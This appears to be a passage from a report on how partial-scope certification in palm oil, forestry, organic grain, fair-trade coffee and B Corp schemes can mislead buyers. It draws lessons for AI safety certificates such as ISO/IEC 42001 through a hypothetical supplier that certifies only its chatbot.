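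The main uncertainty in the estimate is how to treat that earlier clearing. Matching the plantations up to 2008 treats it as a pre-existing difference. Carlson and colleagues also matched them only up to 2003, the year before the RSPO's foundation. In that comparison, deforestation was 36% higher than expected four to eight years before certification, and the 20% fall afterward was not statistically significant. Companies may have hurried to clear land before the rules applied to them, or they may have been finishing the plantation so that the mill could open. Researchers cannot tell which from the satellite record.

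Results for timber are mixed too, even for outcomes within the certified scope. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, compared logging concessions certified by the Forest Stewardship Council with uncertified ones in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, between 2000 and 2008. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points and the incidence of air pollution by 31%, but increased the area of forest perforated by gaps by about 4 square kilometers on average. They matched similar places, but unmeasured differences between the concessions could still affect the results.

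### What certified companies do with their other land

If a company must protect forest on its certified plantations, it might clear more on its uncertified ones. Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020) tested this in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*. They followed about 48,000 forested points in Kalimantan from 2004 to 2016 and recorded when each lost its trees. They then checked whether the risk of forest loss on a company's uncertified land changed as the company's group certified more of its holdings. The analysis controls for lasting differences between plantations, such as poor soil or a careless owner, so these should not distort the result.

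They found no sign that groups had shifted clearing to their uncertified land. Across all of this land, the risk of deforestation did not change significantly. It fell in the officially designated forest estate, where growing oil palm is largely illegal. A ten-percentage-point rise in the certified share of a group's land was associated with a fall of about 0.14 percentage points in the yearly chance that a point would lose its forest.

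This study is the most direct evidence on the retailer's worry, and it is mildly reassuring. But the RSPO also has rules for its members' uncertified land, which may explain the result. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rules for systems that a certificate holder leaves out of scope. The study cannot show whether companies would behave as well outside the scope without such rules.

Heilmayr and colleagues could also have missed some of the clearing. They lacked data on how ownership changed over the years, so a group that sold its forested land would have appeared to clear less forest without protecting any. They also did not cover Papua, a heavily forested region into which the industry is expanding.

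Certification also affected land that belonged to other people. As more of an area's mills became certified, deforestation fell inside the forest estate and rose on land zoned for farming and other uses. Heilmayr and colleagues suspect that certified mills asked their suppliers for proof of legal origin, and that small farmers then cleared land elsewhere. Their middle estimate of the combined direct and indirect effects is that certification saved 52 square kilometers of forest in Kalimantan, though the range includes a net loss. Oil-palm concessions there lost about 14,400 square kilometers of forest after the first Indonesian certificate in 2009.

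In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) studied all the plantations they could link to a company that had promised to stop deforestation, not only certified ones. Such a promise covers the whole business, so it is a useful contrast to a narrowly scoped certificate. Where the mill's owner had made the promise, deforestation fell from 7.10% a year in 2001–2012 to 0.48% in 2018–2020. Where the owner had not, it fell from 7.12% to 0.62%. The promise therefore accounts for a difference of only 0.12 percentage points, which is far too small to distinguish from zero with these data.

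Stigler and colleagues attribute the general fall to economic and policy conditions that left growers less able and less willing to clear forest. A buyer checking a committed company in 2020 would have found an excellent record and might have credited the company's promise, although companies without one had improved just as much. The study's main weakness is that so little clearing took place anywhere in those three years that the promises were hardly tested. The researchers could also link only 56% of concessions to a mill. AI buyers could misread a quiet period in the same way. A supplier's uncertified systems may have caused no trouble because its policies work, or because nobody has yet used the systems for anything difficult.

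### Companies that publish only their better results

Companies can also publish their more flattering indicators to obscure poorer overall performance, a practice Marquis and Toffel call "selective disclosure" in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. Choosing which AI system to certify could serve the same purpose.

Marquis and Toffel compared the environmental reporting of 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to greater scrutiny and to international norms of openness. The worst polluters have the most to hide, but they also attract the most attention and risk more if someone catches them.

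Companies and countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that scrutiny was the cause. The companies also weren't choosing the scope of a certificate, so the pattern may not apply to AI safety certificates. If it does, famous AI developers will find it harder than little-known suppliers to use a narrow certificate to draw attention away from poor safety elsewhere. Buyers would then have most reason to ask about scope when journalists and campaigners ignore the company.

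### What a study of AI certificates would need

None of these studies covers AI certificates, so their results apply to AI only by analogy. A direct study would need a list of certificate holders, the systems inside and outside each scope, and an independent measure of the holders' conduct. Public registries are a poor starting point while entries such as Anthropic's omit the products covered.

Researchers could borrow Edelman's approach and run outside tests of products on sale. They could send the same invented applications to many ranking tools, changing only the applicant's age or sex, and compare uncertified tools from companies like Larkin with tools from companies that hold no certificate. If the failure rates differed as much as they did for TRUSTe, 5.4% against 2.5%, the study would need about 700 tools in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be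 that many to test. Scoring the size of each tool's bias, instead of recording a pass or a failure, would reduce the number needed.

To study whether companies choose their better systems for certification, researchers would have to test a company's certified systems as well as its uncertified ones, preferably with results from before the company applied. Otherwise they could not tell whether a certified system was better from the start or improved because of the audit. They could test unreleased models and internal agents only with the company's permission, whereas a satellite can photograph a plantation without its owner's permission.

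## Cases from forest certification

A forest-management certificate covers a defined area of forest, while a chain-of-custody certificate covers the wood's path from the forest to the finished product. One corporate group can therefore own certified forest, uncertified forest and certified paper mills.

The palm-oil studies compared hundreds of plantations by satellite. The timber cases involve only a few companies, but we also know what some of them said about their certificates, who objected and how the owners of the labels responded. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) own the labels. PEFC endorses national schemes and leaves the audits to independent certification bodies.

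### Asia Pulp and Paper loses the FSC logo

Asia Pulp and Paper (APP) is the main pulp and paper business of the Indonesian conglomerate Sinar Mas. In 2007, companies in APP's group held FSC certificates and could use FSC's name and trademarks while APP was turning natural forest in Indonesia into plantations. FSC ended the association that October. *Forest Stewardship Council dissociates with Asia Pulp and Paper* (2007) cites "substantial publicly available information", including reports from WWF and Greenpeace, that linked APP to destructive forestry. Every company in which APP was the majority shareholder lost the right to use the trademarks, regardless of its own audit results.

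A certificate can mislead because it is false, because the holder claims more than it covers, or because buyers draw a wrong conclusion from it. FSC's concern about APP was of the third kind. It feared damage to its reputation if customers saw its logo on the products of a company that was clearing natural forest. FSC did not allege that any APP certificate was false or that APP had misdescribed one, and it offered no evidence of what buyers believed.

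In 2007, FSC was still circulating a draft policy for such cases. FSC (2024) now describes APP's clearing as a violation of its Policy for Association, which sets conditions on the conduct of a certificate holder's whole corporate group. APP seems to have lost the logo before that policy existed, and its case was one reason FSC wrote it.

Eco-Business' *Forest Stewardship Council lifts suspension of Asia Pulp & Paper harms remedy process* reports that the break cost APP an estimated $300 million in a single year, as Staples, Woolworths, Walmart and other customers stopped buying. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of losing the logo from the effect of the bad publicity that led to it, but it suggests that large professional buyers cared about what APP did outside the certified products.

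### What APP said about its other certificates

APP still had other certificates. In December 2011 the Sumatran coalition Eyes on the Forest published a report accusing APP of greenwash. The company replied in a press release that it was "certified by many of the world's leading authorities on sustainable forest management", and named six schemes and auditors. WWF (2012) wrote to five of them, including PEFC, to ask what they had certified. WWF opposed APP in this dispute, but it printed many of the replies at length.

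The certification body SGS issued PEFC chain-of-custody certificates for eight paper mills. SGS explained that the mills imported all their PEFC-certified material because, as far as it knew, Indonesia had no PEFC-certified forests. The paper could properly carry the PEFC logo, but a buyer could learn nothing about Indonesian forests from the logo. SGS also checked the legality of most of APP's plantations, but not of its operations in natural forest. The French body AFNOR awarded the EU Ecolabel to two brands of photocopy paper.

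Only the Indonesian scheme LEI partly supported APP's claim. Six companies had plantation management certificates under LEI's standard, and LEI accepted sustainability claims for the companies that had passed. Most of the other items on APP's list were real certificates, but for something other than forest management. APP's claim therefore went beyond its certificates. It did so more clearly than Larkin's sentence about "our AI" does, because APP changed what the certificates were about as well as their scope.

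PEFC told WWF that its chain-of-custody certificates "cannot be claimed to demonstrate a company's sustainability". It also said that it could not stop APP from mentioning certificates it held, and suggested that APP could improve the statement by naming the production lines. PEFC had meanwhile filed complaints with SGS after Greenpeace supplied evidence of possible rule-breaking in the mills. PEFC (2013) announced that the investigations, which SGS commissioned, had found that APP applied the chain-of-custody rules correctly, so the certificates were accurate as far as anyone established.

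More recent certificates include a warning against a different mistake, which is to assume that all paper from a certified mill is certified. SCS (2024), a certification body, certified APP's Perawang mill under PEFC's chain-of-custody standard until January 2029. The certificate "cannot be presented as evidence that certified wood products have been supplied", because a certified mill can also sell uncertified paper. Only the sales documents show which kind a customer received. A copy of the certificate is on the website for Moldova's public tenders, presumably because a bidder submitted it. A purchasing officer there would need to read that warning and then ask for the sales documents.

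APP's use of a label can also depend on what its suppliers do. In October 2026 the Singapore Environment Council restricted APP's use of the council's green label after three of the company's wood suppliers were linked to fires that caused haze in Singapore. APP insisted that this was not a suspension, according to CNA's *Indonesian firm APP says green label restrictions are not a suspension* (2026).

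### When a certified company and an excluded one share an owner

Paper Excellence, a North American pulp and paper company now called Domtar, has held FSC certificates since 2008. They cover more than 7 million hectares of forest, along with mills and processing plants. The company's owner, Jackson Wijaya, is a member of the family that owns Sinar Mas. For years Paper Excellence denied any corporate link with Asia Pulp & Paper (APP).

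Campaigners did not believe the denials. WWF (2021) objected on these grounds when Paper Excellence set out to buy the original Domtar. In November 2023, Greenpeace Canada and the Indonesian group Auriga Nusantara asked FSC to cut ties with Paper Excellence as well. ICIJ's *NGOs call for Forest Stewardship Council to cut ties* reports that their evidence included leaked emails showing that staff moved freely between the two companies. Earlier that year, FSC had said that it found "no majority ownership relationship". Its 2007 decision covered only companies under APP's majority control, and Wijaya owned Paper Excellence himself.

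In November 2024 a notice to the European Commission showed that Wijaya was about to take control of APP from his father. The certified company and the excluded one would then have the same owner. Domtar says the two remain separate, with "no operational overlap and independent governance structures".

The news also disrupted APP's attempt to return to FSC. Since 2023, FSC has let excluded companies become eligible again if they repair the harm they caused and an outside verifier confirms it. APP signed an agreement to do so in May 2024, but FSC suspended the agreement in January 2025 and commissioned a legal review of the links between APP and Domtar. Pulpapernews' *FSC extends suspension of APP's remedy process* (2025) reports that the first law firm had a conflict of interest involving Domtar, so FSC had to find another.

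FSC let APP resume the remedy process in July 2025, before the lawyers had finished their review. In *Stakeholders call for scaled up and accelerated remedy*, FSC argued that APP would have to make amends whatever the review concluded, and that further delay would hurt the people owed amends. The Forest Peoples Programme, a British campaign group, told the environmental news site Mongabay that it had been led to believe the review would decide whether APP could re-enter the process. Thirteen organizations called on FSC to complete the investigation and to revoke Domtar's certificates until APP kept its promises on deforestation and communities.

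Restoring damaged forest is useful whoever owns Domtar, but the review also affects Domtar's customers, who are buying certified products today. If the lawyers find that the two companies form one group, Domtar could lose its certificates and have to go through the same process as APP. FSC promised to publish a summary of the conclusions but appears not to have done so by December 2026. That month, Domtar announced that it ranked 16th among the world's most sustainable private companies, according to PaperAge's *Domtar Named Among World's 25 Most Sustainable Private Companies* (2026).

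No one in this dispute has shown that Domtar's certificates are wrong about its own forests and mills, but it is doubtful what a customer may conclude from them about the rest of the corporate group. FSC requires a certificate holder's whole group to avoid certain destructive activities. Larkin's retailer had no such rule to rely on when it drew a conclusion about Larkin's other systems. The FSC rule makes it more reasonable to trust the group, so it can mislead people if FSC takes years to establish which companies belong to the group.

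### Industrial Forest Plantation and the land left out

Industrial Forest Plantation (IFP) grows acacia and eucalyptus on a 100,989-hectare concession in Indonesian Borneo. In November 2024 the auditor Mutuagung Lestari certified IFP's forest management on 81,533 of those hectares under the Indonesian scheme that PEFC endorses. The scheme does not accept land where a company has converted natural forest to plantation since the end of 2010, so IFP left out the other 19,456 hectares, where clearing had continued after that date, much of it in 2023.

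Hans Nicholas Jong's Mongabay article *Green labeler PEFC under fire for certifying Indonesian firm clearing orangutan habitat* (2025) made the case widely known. It drew on work by Earthsight, a British investigative group, which calls IFP the second-largest deforester in Indonesia in recent years and says the certificate lets the company market its wood as sustainable.

The share of land in scope gives a flattering picture of the company. About 81% of the concession is certified, but IFP's management plan sets aside 58,666 hectares for protection and 41,959 for cultivation, according to PT Mutuagung Lestari's *Summary of Surveillance I Audit Results* (2026). If all the excluded land is plantation, the certificate leaves out about 46% of the area where IFP grows wood.

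The published figures also conflict. Earthsight's *PEFC Forest Management certification issued to PT Mayawana Persada* (2026), an open letter from 18 organizations, quotes Mutu's acknowledgment in its audit report that IFP cleared 29,075 hectares of natural forest between April 2010 and June 2024. That is about 9,600 hectares more than IFP excluded from the certificate. Some of the clearing may have happened before the cutoff at the end of 2010, but Jong reports nearly 22,000 hectares for 2016 to 2022 alone, which is also more than the excluded area. The counts may define natural forest differently. If they don't, the certificate includes some ineligible land and is wrong about the area it covers. Comparing a detailed map of the certified blocks with the clearing since 2010 would show whether it includes such land.

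Mutu's auditors returned in autumn 2025, reported no major failures and confirmed that IFP complied with the standard. Their summary gives the concession's full area beside the company's name near the top, so someone who reads only the first few pages could easily think the verdict covers all 100,989 hectares. Mutu had also emailed 53 interested parties for comment and received none, and the villagers it interviewed supported the company. But the 18 organizations describe continuing conflict with local communities and confrontations involving the police.

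### The replies from IFP, Mutu and PEFC

IFP rejects Earthsight's findings. It says that the ministry approved all its clearing and that it stopped logging natural forest at the end of 2023. Auriga Nusantara's analysis shows more than 1,000 hectares of forest loss in the concession in 2024. Official approval is a good answer to a charge of illegal logging, but it doesn't show buyers whether the company protects forest.

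IFP also adopted a company-wide policy against significant conversion of natural forest in August 2023, but according to the audit report it cleared another 334 hectares between then and June 2024. Mutu told Earthsight that it had classed 3,176 hectares of clearing in 2022 and 2023 as major failures and had required IFP to stop and to prepare a restoration plan. Mutu still considered the company compliant, and IFP kept its certificate, because the land cleared after 2010 was outside the certified scope.

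PEFC saw no clear evidence of a procedural error. In *The 'Paradox' of Certification* (2025), it argues that certification "creates obligations, not rewards". It reasons that no company has an incentive to clear forest for the sake of the label, because converted land can never supply certified wood. It also says auditors check that wood from the excluded blocks stays out of the certified supply.

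Earthsight replies that a company can keep clearing new land while it earns the label on its older blocks. PEFC is right that the cutoff removes any reward for the newly cleared land, but IFP can still sell the wood from that land without a label, and the clearing does not endanger the certificate for the older blocks. Certification therefore gives a company that plans to clear more forest little reason to stop.

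PEFC conceded much of this within two months. Its secretary general, Michael Berger, wrote to Earthsight that partial certification "raises legitimate integrity and perception concerns" in Indonesia (PEFC, 2026). He accepted that its results can follow the rules but disappoint people who expect a certificate holder to manage its entire concession sustainably. He wrote that PEFC would work with the Indonesian scheme on temporary safeguards and consider whether violations elsewhere in a corporate group should affect a company's eligibility, but he did not promise to withdraw IFP's certificate.

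Berger's letter also concerned a second company, Mayawana Persada, which Mutu certified in October 2025. According to the audit report, Mayawana had converted 34,740 hectares of natural forest since the end of 2010. In March 2024, the forestry ministry had ordered it to stop logging. The 18 organizations say the two certificate holders have cleared more natural forest this decade than any other company in Indonesia's industrial plantation sector.

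The complaint in this case is mainly about the third way to mislead. A customer sees a sustainability label on wood from IFP and assumes that IFP does not clear natural forest. Neither Jong's article nor the open letter quotes an advertisement in which IFP claims more than its certificate covers. Berger's letter suggests that PEFC thinks the customer's assumption is common, though PEFC did not say that it had measured how common it is.

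Speare-Cole (2026) reports in *Tree-mendous defeat for greenwashing* that PEFC's British arm agreed to revise its claims about certified timber after Friends of the Earth complained to the Advertising Standards Authority in 2026. The complaint followed research into risks in the supply of Malaysian wood. The dispute was about whether certified timber itself was free from harm, which is a separate problem from that of uncertified land.

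### One supplier under two labels

Two labels have treated APRIL, Indonesia's second-largest pulp and paper producer, very differently. APRIL has been outside FSC since 2013 and signed an agreement in 2023 to work towards rejoining. In May 2026 it announced that it would buy wood from IFP and Mayawana. It was short of wood because the government had revoked the permits of four of its long-term suppliers.

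FSC (2026) had already suspended APRIL's agreement over a violent incident at a related company. In June 2026 it decided that APRIL had met the conditions for ending that suspension, but kept it in place because APRIL planned to buy from IFP. IFP itself can still sell certified wood under PEFC's rules, so a buyer who treats the two logos as equivalent will be wrong about at least one of them.

APRIL also moved the cutoff date for its suppliers from 2015 to the end of 2020 and said this aligned it with FSC. But IFP and Mayawana together lost more than 54,000 hectares of forest after 2020, according to data cited by Mongabay. APRIL's new policy makes sense only if the cutoff applies to the land where the wood grew, not to the company that sells it. Like PEFC's rule, it lets a supplier qualify with one part of its land regardless of forest loss on the rest.

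Kim Carstensen, who used to run FSC and now advises APRIL part-time, sees "clear risks" in the purchases but thinks companies that have cleared forest should have a chance to improve. He points to Brazil, where the need for FSC certification helped make it normal for pulp companies to stop deforestation. Aron White of Earthsight calls APRIL's approach an amnesty because it does not require the suppliers to repair anything. Carstensen's argument would be stronger if APRIL made its purchases conditional on restoration. White says this condition would give APRIL real influence over the two suppliers.

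APRIL may now need outside wood even more. In November 2026 the Indonesian government revoked an APRIL subsidiary's permit for 338,536 hectares because of alleged peat fires and unauthorized land use, according to MET Magazine's *Indonesia Revokes Forestry Licence for APRIL Group's RAPP in Riau*.

### How far the cases apply to AI

We know about these companies because campaigners investigated them, and campaigners look for the worst offenders. The cases show how a true certificate can coexist with bad conduct by its holder, but not how often this happens. The two Indonesian concessions together cover less than a thousandth of the 330 million hectares certified under PEFC worldwide, but that fraction doesn't measure how common bad conduct is, because no one has examined most of the other holders in this way.

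*New report warns of rising deforestation risks in Indonesia's pulp supply chain* (Hasyim, 2025) describes an analysis by the supply-chain monitor Trase. More than 80% of the deforestation Trase recorded since 2015 took place in concessions that do not supply the major mills and so fall outside the mills' sustainability commitments. The analysis covers the industry rather than a few notorious companies, but it compares suppliers with non-suppliers, so it cannot show how many certificate holders clear forest on their uncertified land.

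The comparison with AI works best when one owner has several units and sells under one name. Larkin could leave its ranking tool outside the scope, as IFP left out its newest plantations, and an auditor asked about the tool could answer as Mutu did. Ownership can cause the same problem in AI as it did with Domtar. If a company with a poor safety record bought Larkin, the chatbot's certificate could remain accurate while customers' beliefs about who owned the chatbot became outdated.

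The comparison with forestry works less well for finding out what a certificate leaves out. A forest has an area and a location, so outsiders could compare IFP's concession with records of forest loss, notice that the figures did not match and question the auditor. AI systems have no standard unit like the hectare, so Larkin could say that it had certified 80% of its systems, but a buyer would learn little from this if the remaining 20% included the one that decides who gets a job interview.

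Software also changes much faster than a forest. Land that IFP cleared in 2023 will still be cleared in 2030, so a fixed cutoff date has a clear meaning. Larkin could repair a biased ranking tool in a month, but a rule that permanently excluded any system with a bad history would punish Larkin for a problem it had fixed.

The buyers also face different risks. A printer who buys certified wood pulp from IFP probably gets what the label describes, and if the label misleads him, it does so about the company he is paying. Larkin's retailer bought the product that no auditor had examined. If the ranking tool is unfair, it will harm the retailer's job applicants.

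## Cases from organic and fair-trade labels

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, had real organic certificates for some of his fields and used them to sell grain that was not organic. Most people who bought organic grain from him did not get what the label described. After Nestlé launched a fair-trade coffee in 2005, critics complained that the company was using one small product to improve the image of a very large business. People call both practices greenwashing, but a rule that stops one may not stop the other.

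### The largest organic fraud in the United States

To sell a crop as organic in the United States, a farmer normally needs a certificate from a body that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has accredited. The certificate may cover just part of a farm business, so the same owner may have both certified and uncertified fields.

Constant had certified fields in Missouri and Nebraska, and he made many of his sales through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he owned in Iowa. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that his grain came from the certified fields. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, he sold more than 11.5 million bushels in those years and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. The sales came to at least $142 million. In 2016 they equaled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown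 in the country.

Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle. Farmers who believed the feed was organic then sold meat that was not organic, and thousands of shoppers paid extra for it.

Constant pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018 and agreed to forfeit $128 million. In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison. He died a few days later, as The Counter's *USDA unveils new rules to combat organic fraud* reports. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him received sentences of 3 to 24 months.

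The U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner of Northeast Iowa Organic Grain Brokerage Pleads Guilty to Fraudulent Sales* lists three reasons why the grain was not organic. Constant had bought some of it from other growers, some came from his certified fields after they had been sprayed with forbidden substances, and the rest was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain. The certificate was therefore wrong about the sprayed fields, but it did not apply to the grain he bought from other growers, and Constant claimed it anyway.

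The bought-in grain was a much larger problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme* describes a related case in which prosecutors accepted that grain from other farmers made up a significant majority of the loss. KBIA's *Missouri Farmer Charged In $140M Organic Fraud Scheme*, a local radio report, says Constant was accused of telling customers that his products were certified because some of them came from his organic farms.

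### Why inspections missed it

An inspector who visited Constant's organic fields could have found organic crops growing there. Modern Farmer's *The Inside Story of One of the Biggest Organic Farm Scams* (2020) explains that Constant used "salting", in which a farmer shows the inspector a small organic crop and later mixes it with a much larger quantity of ordinary grain. The article also blames irregular and incomplete audits.

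To catch him, an inspector would have had to compare what he sold with what his land could grow. Some inspectors do ask about this. The owner of Darthia Farm in Maine told Modern Farmer (*Can You Trust the Organic Food Label?*, 2023) that the inspector asks how much seed the farm bought, how much it planted, what it harvested and what it sold. A farm that sells ten times its harvest would have to falsify its records to give consistent answers.

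*Just the Facts, Please*, the Organic Trade Association's 2021 defense of organic certification, calls matching sales to acreage a "legitimate soft spot", though it adds that inspectors should already have been doing this at every visit. Even a careful comparison would have missed the grain from Constant's sprayed fields, because the quantities would have been plausible. Detecting that grain would have required a chemical test or a closer look at what he had bought and applied.

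Each year, certification bodies must test samples from at least 5% of the operations they certify, according to the Organic Trade Association. If they chose 5% at random, a farm would have about a one-in-three chance of being tested at least once in eight years. Even then, the laboratory would find nothing wrong if the inspector sampled a plot that really was organic.

Constant also gave false information about the land. In May 2015 he and another man signed a form, of a kind that accompanies applications to certify land, stating that nobody had used chemicals on certain parcels for three years. The other man claimed to own or farm the parcels but had no connection with them. More certified land on paper makes larger sales look plausible, so comparing sales with acreage works only if someone has checked the acreage.

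Critics blame the way certification bodies work. Organic Insider's *Will the USDA Finally Address the Growing Organic Fraud Problem* (2020) says they depend on fees from the farms they inspect, arrange the annual visits in advance and choose which farms get surprise visits. Mark Kastel, who runs the watchdog group OrganicEye, told the newsletter that some farmers describe "drive-by inspections" in which inspectors don't look at all the fields. He was quoted earlier in *Missouri Farmer Pleads Guilty To $140 Million Organic Grain Fraud Scheme* (Morris, 2018) as saying that catching such fraud takes skilled investigators who can trace the chemicals used on a crop. Kastel is a campaigner who relies partly on farmers' accounts, so his statements cannot establish how common poor inspections are.

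The same newsletter describes a simpler case in which officials already had the figures they needed. Bernard Saul of Idaho sold 7 million pounds of alfalfa seed as organic between 2010 and the fall of 2015. According to records he had submitted to state officials, his farm could grow at most 50,000 pounds a year. Six harvests would have produced at most 300,000 pounds, so he sold more than 23 times what his farm could have grown.

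People in the trade suspected Constant long before prosecutors charged him. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, recalls warning readers about him in 2007, three years before the period his plea covers. Other people in the industry eventually reported him.

Farm inspections also covered only one stage of a long supply chain. USDA's *National Organic Program; Strengthening Organic Enforcement*, the 2020 proposal for stricter rules, traces organic corn from a certified farm to a carton of eggs through trucks, a grain elevator, a commodity trader and a broker, none of which has a certificate. In a South Dakota case, after USDA revoked a seller's certificates, the people responsible set up new brokerages that did not need any. USDA's final rule, which took effect in March 2023, requires more of these businesses to be certified and adds certificates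 for imports.

None of this shows that fraud is typical of organic farming. The Organic Trade Association counted more than 28,000 certified operations in the United States in 2021 and called Constant an exception. But investigators find only some of the fraud, so the number of prosecutions doesn't show how rare it is.

### A real certificate shown for the wrong goods

In another grain case, prosecutors charged two farmers in Cottonwood County, Minnesota, over sales worth $46 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Two Cottonwood County Farmers* alleges that one of them gave buyers copies of his organic certificate without telling them that he had grown the grain with chemical fertilizers and pesticides.

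Larkin would come close to this if the retailer asked whether anyone had audited the applicant-ranking tool and Larkin sent the chatbot certificate in reply, which covers a different product.

The word "organic" in a company's name can have a similar effect. Suppose a company called Meadow Organics sells certified oats and uncertified biscuits. The name appears on both packets, and a hurried shopper could easily assume both products are organic. The company might reply that "Organics" on the biscuit packet is only part of its name.

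US rules require certification for farm products sold, labelled or represented as organic, with exceptions such as very small sellers, and set conditions according to the share of organic ingredients. If a packet represents biscuits made with organic oats as organic, the rules apply to the biscuits, even though the oats qualify. It is harder to judge whether the packet does this when "organic" is part of a name than when it appears in a statement such as "made from organic wheat".

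Uncertified sellers often use the word "organic". The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) reports that USDA had 327 cases in progress at the end of 2023. Of these, 69% concerned uncertified businesses making organic claims, and only 12% concerned fraud. These cases are allegations, and the total includes claims on websites as well as any in brand names. Of the 499 cases USDA closed that year, 60% ended with the business complying voluntarily, for example by removing the claim or getting certified.

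USDA can act on these complaints because the law restricts use of the word "organic". Larkin could call itself Larkin Responsible AI without applying to any certification body, and the name would appear beside all five of its systems.

### Nestlé's Partners' Blend

Nestlé launched Partners' Blend in Britain in October 2005 under its Nescafé brand. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the Fairtrade mark there, certified the coffee. Food Ingredients First's *Nestlé to Launch Fairtrade certified coffee* describes the suppliers as smallholders in Ethiopia and El Salvador, including more than 200 in four Salvadoran cooperatives. The Independent reported that growers would get 33p a kilo for their beans instead of the market price of about 25p.

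Partners' Blend also gave Nestlé a way to reach new customers. FoodNavigator's *Nestlé UK launches first fair trade coffee* (2005) quotes the company's market research, which found people who did not regularly buy fair-trade coffee but were "predisposed" to it. Selling them what they wanted was not improper, and those who bought Partners' Blend got certified coffee.

Critics were more concerned with how the certified coffee would help the rest of Nestlé. The campaign group Baby Milk Action, which had long opposed the company's marketing of infant formula, warned that certifying a Nestlé product could damage the label's image, according to Mongabay's *Nestle introduces fairtrade coffee, eco-friendly product goes mainstream* (2005).

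The campaign blog post *Nestlé Fairtrade whitewash 2007* (Boycott Nestlé, 2007) reproduces an advertisement for Nestlé's Partners' Blend coffee with the headline "Coffee with a conscience". The post calls the coffee a "token" product that Nestlé used to improve its image without changing its conduct. The advertisement names Partners' Blend and describes its story as "one of hope", which is literally a claim about one coffee, so Nestlé stayed closer to the scope of its certification than Larkin did with "our AI". The campaigners objected to what readers would conclude about Nestlé, but offered no survey of readers' actual conclusions.

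If shoppers reacted like the coffee drinkers in Anagnostou and colleagues' experiment, the campaigners were partly right. Partners' Blend would have improved Nestlé's reputation but made ordinary Nescafé look worse beside it.

Boycott Nestlé (2009) puts the certified part at only 0.1% of the coffee farmers who depended on Nestlé. The figure comes from opponents of the company and counts farmers rather than coffee, so the share of beans could be higher or lower. But even if it were 1%, a shopper could have learned almost nothing from Partners' Blend about how Nestlé bought the other 99% of its coffee.

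Nestlé had also selected its scope in an ordinary way, by choosing a part of its business that was easy to certify. According to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on International Development Minutes of Evidence*, a company witness told MPs in 2007 that Nestlé had set up the Ethiopian and Salvadoran projects under its own sustainability criteria while it held confidential talks with the Fairtrade Foundation. The witness said Nestlé then realized that "with a few small adjustments" the coffee could be certified.

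### Did the first product lead to more?

The Fairtrade Foundation saw the small launch of Nestlé's fair-trade coffee as a first step. Its director, Harriet Lamb, called the launch "a turning point for us and for the coffee growers". The foundation expected it to put pressure on Kraft, Procter & Gamble and Sara Lee to follow. Other supporters hoped that Nestlé itself would change once it had a fair-trade product to sell.

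This is a serious argument for accepting partial certification. If the foundation had refused to certify anything until Nestlé bought all its coffee on fair-trade terms, Nestlé would probably have certified nothing, and the growers who supplied Partners' Blend would not have received the higher price. The argument also implies a prediction that later certifications can test.

By 2007 Nestlé was selling Partners' Blend in Ireland too. Its second Fairtrade product, the four-finger KitKat chocolate bar sold in Britain and Ireland, came in January 2010, more than four years after the first. Boycott Nestlé said the bar accounted for just over 1% of the cocoa Nestlé bought, and concluded that the predicted change in Nestlé's dealings with coffee farmers had not happened. In 2020 Nestlé moved KitKat from Fairtrade to the Rainforest Alliance, another certification scheme.

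Partners' Blend led to the certification of KitKat, which helped cocoa growers significantly. But the certified share of Nestlé's coffee business stayed tiny in the first four years, and the KitKat certification did not last. A shopper in 2005 who took Partners' Blend as a sign of where Nestlé's coffee buying was heading would have been too optimistic. These facts are not enough to test the foundation's other prediction, about pressure on rival roasters, and nobody can know what Nestlé would have done without Partners' Blend.

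Nestlé still uses the coffee in its publicity. On its American website, Nescafé presents the 2005 launch as a result of its quest to become "one of the world's most sustainable coffee brands".

AI companies could make the same case for starting small. Larkin might say that the chatbot is only the first of its systems to be audited. A buyer can test this by asking when the other four will be audited. If Larkin has a schedule and has met the first deadline, the certificate is some evidence of a wider effort, but the promise has little value if the chatbot is still the only certified system four years later.

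### B Corp certificates for parts of large groups

B Corp certification was meant to cover a company as a whole. The nonprofit B Lab awards it to companies that meet its standards for social and environmental performance, openness and legal accountability. But B Lab also certifies subsidiaries of larger groups. It certified Nestlé's Nespresso and Unilever Australia in 2022, and Nestlé Health Science in 2023.

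A certificate for all of Nespresso therefore covers only part of Nestlé. As with ISO/IEC 42001, buyers who hear that an assessor examined "the company" need to know which company the assessor meant.

Dr. Bronner's, an American soap maker and then a certified B Corp, joined other B Corps in an open letter of objection in June 2022. In January 2023 it wrote privately to B Lab, warning that it would probably leave unless B Lab improved its standards. It announced its departure in early 2025 and began removing the logo from its packaging, according to Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner's Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification*. The company said that the certification of multinationals showed B Lab was not committed to "ensuring that the certification won't be used to mislead consumers".

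Part of the dispute is about Nespresso itself. BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing* describes accusations in 2020 that some of Nespresso's coffee suppliers in Guatemala employed young children. Nespresso said at the time that it had zero tolerance of child labor and would act immediately. If Nespresso's supply chain had serious faults when B Lab certified the company, B Lab's standards or checks were too weak, and certifying all of Nestlé by the same methods would not have helped.

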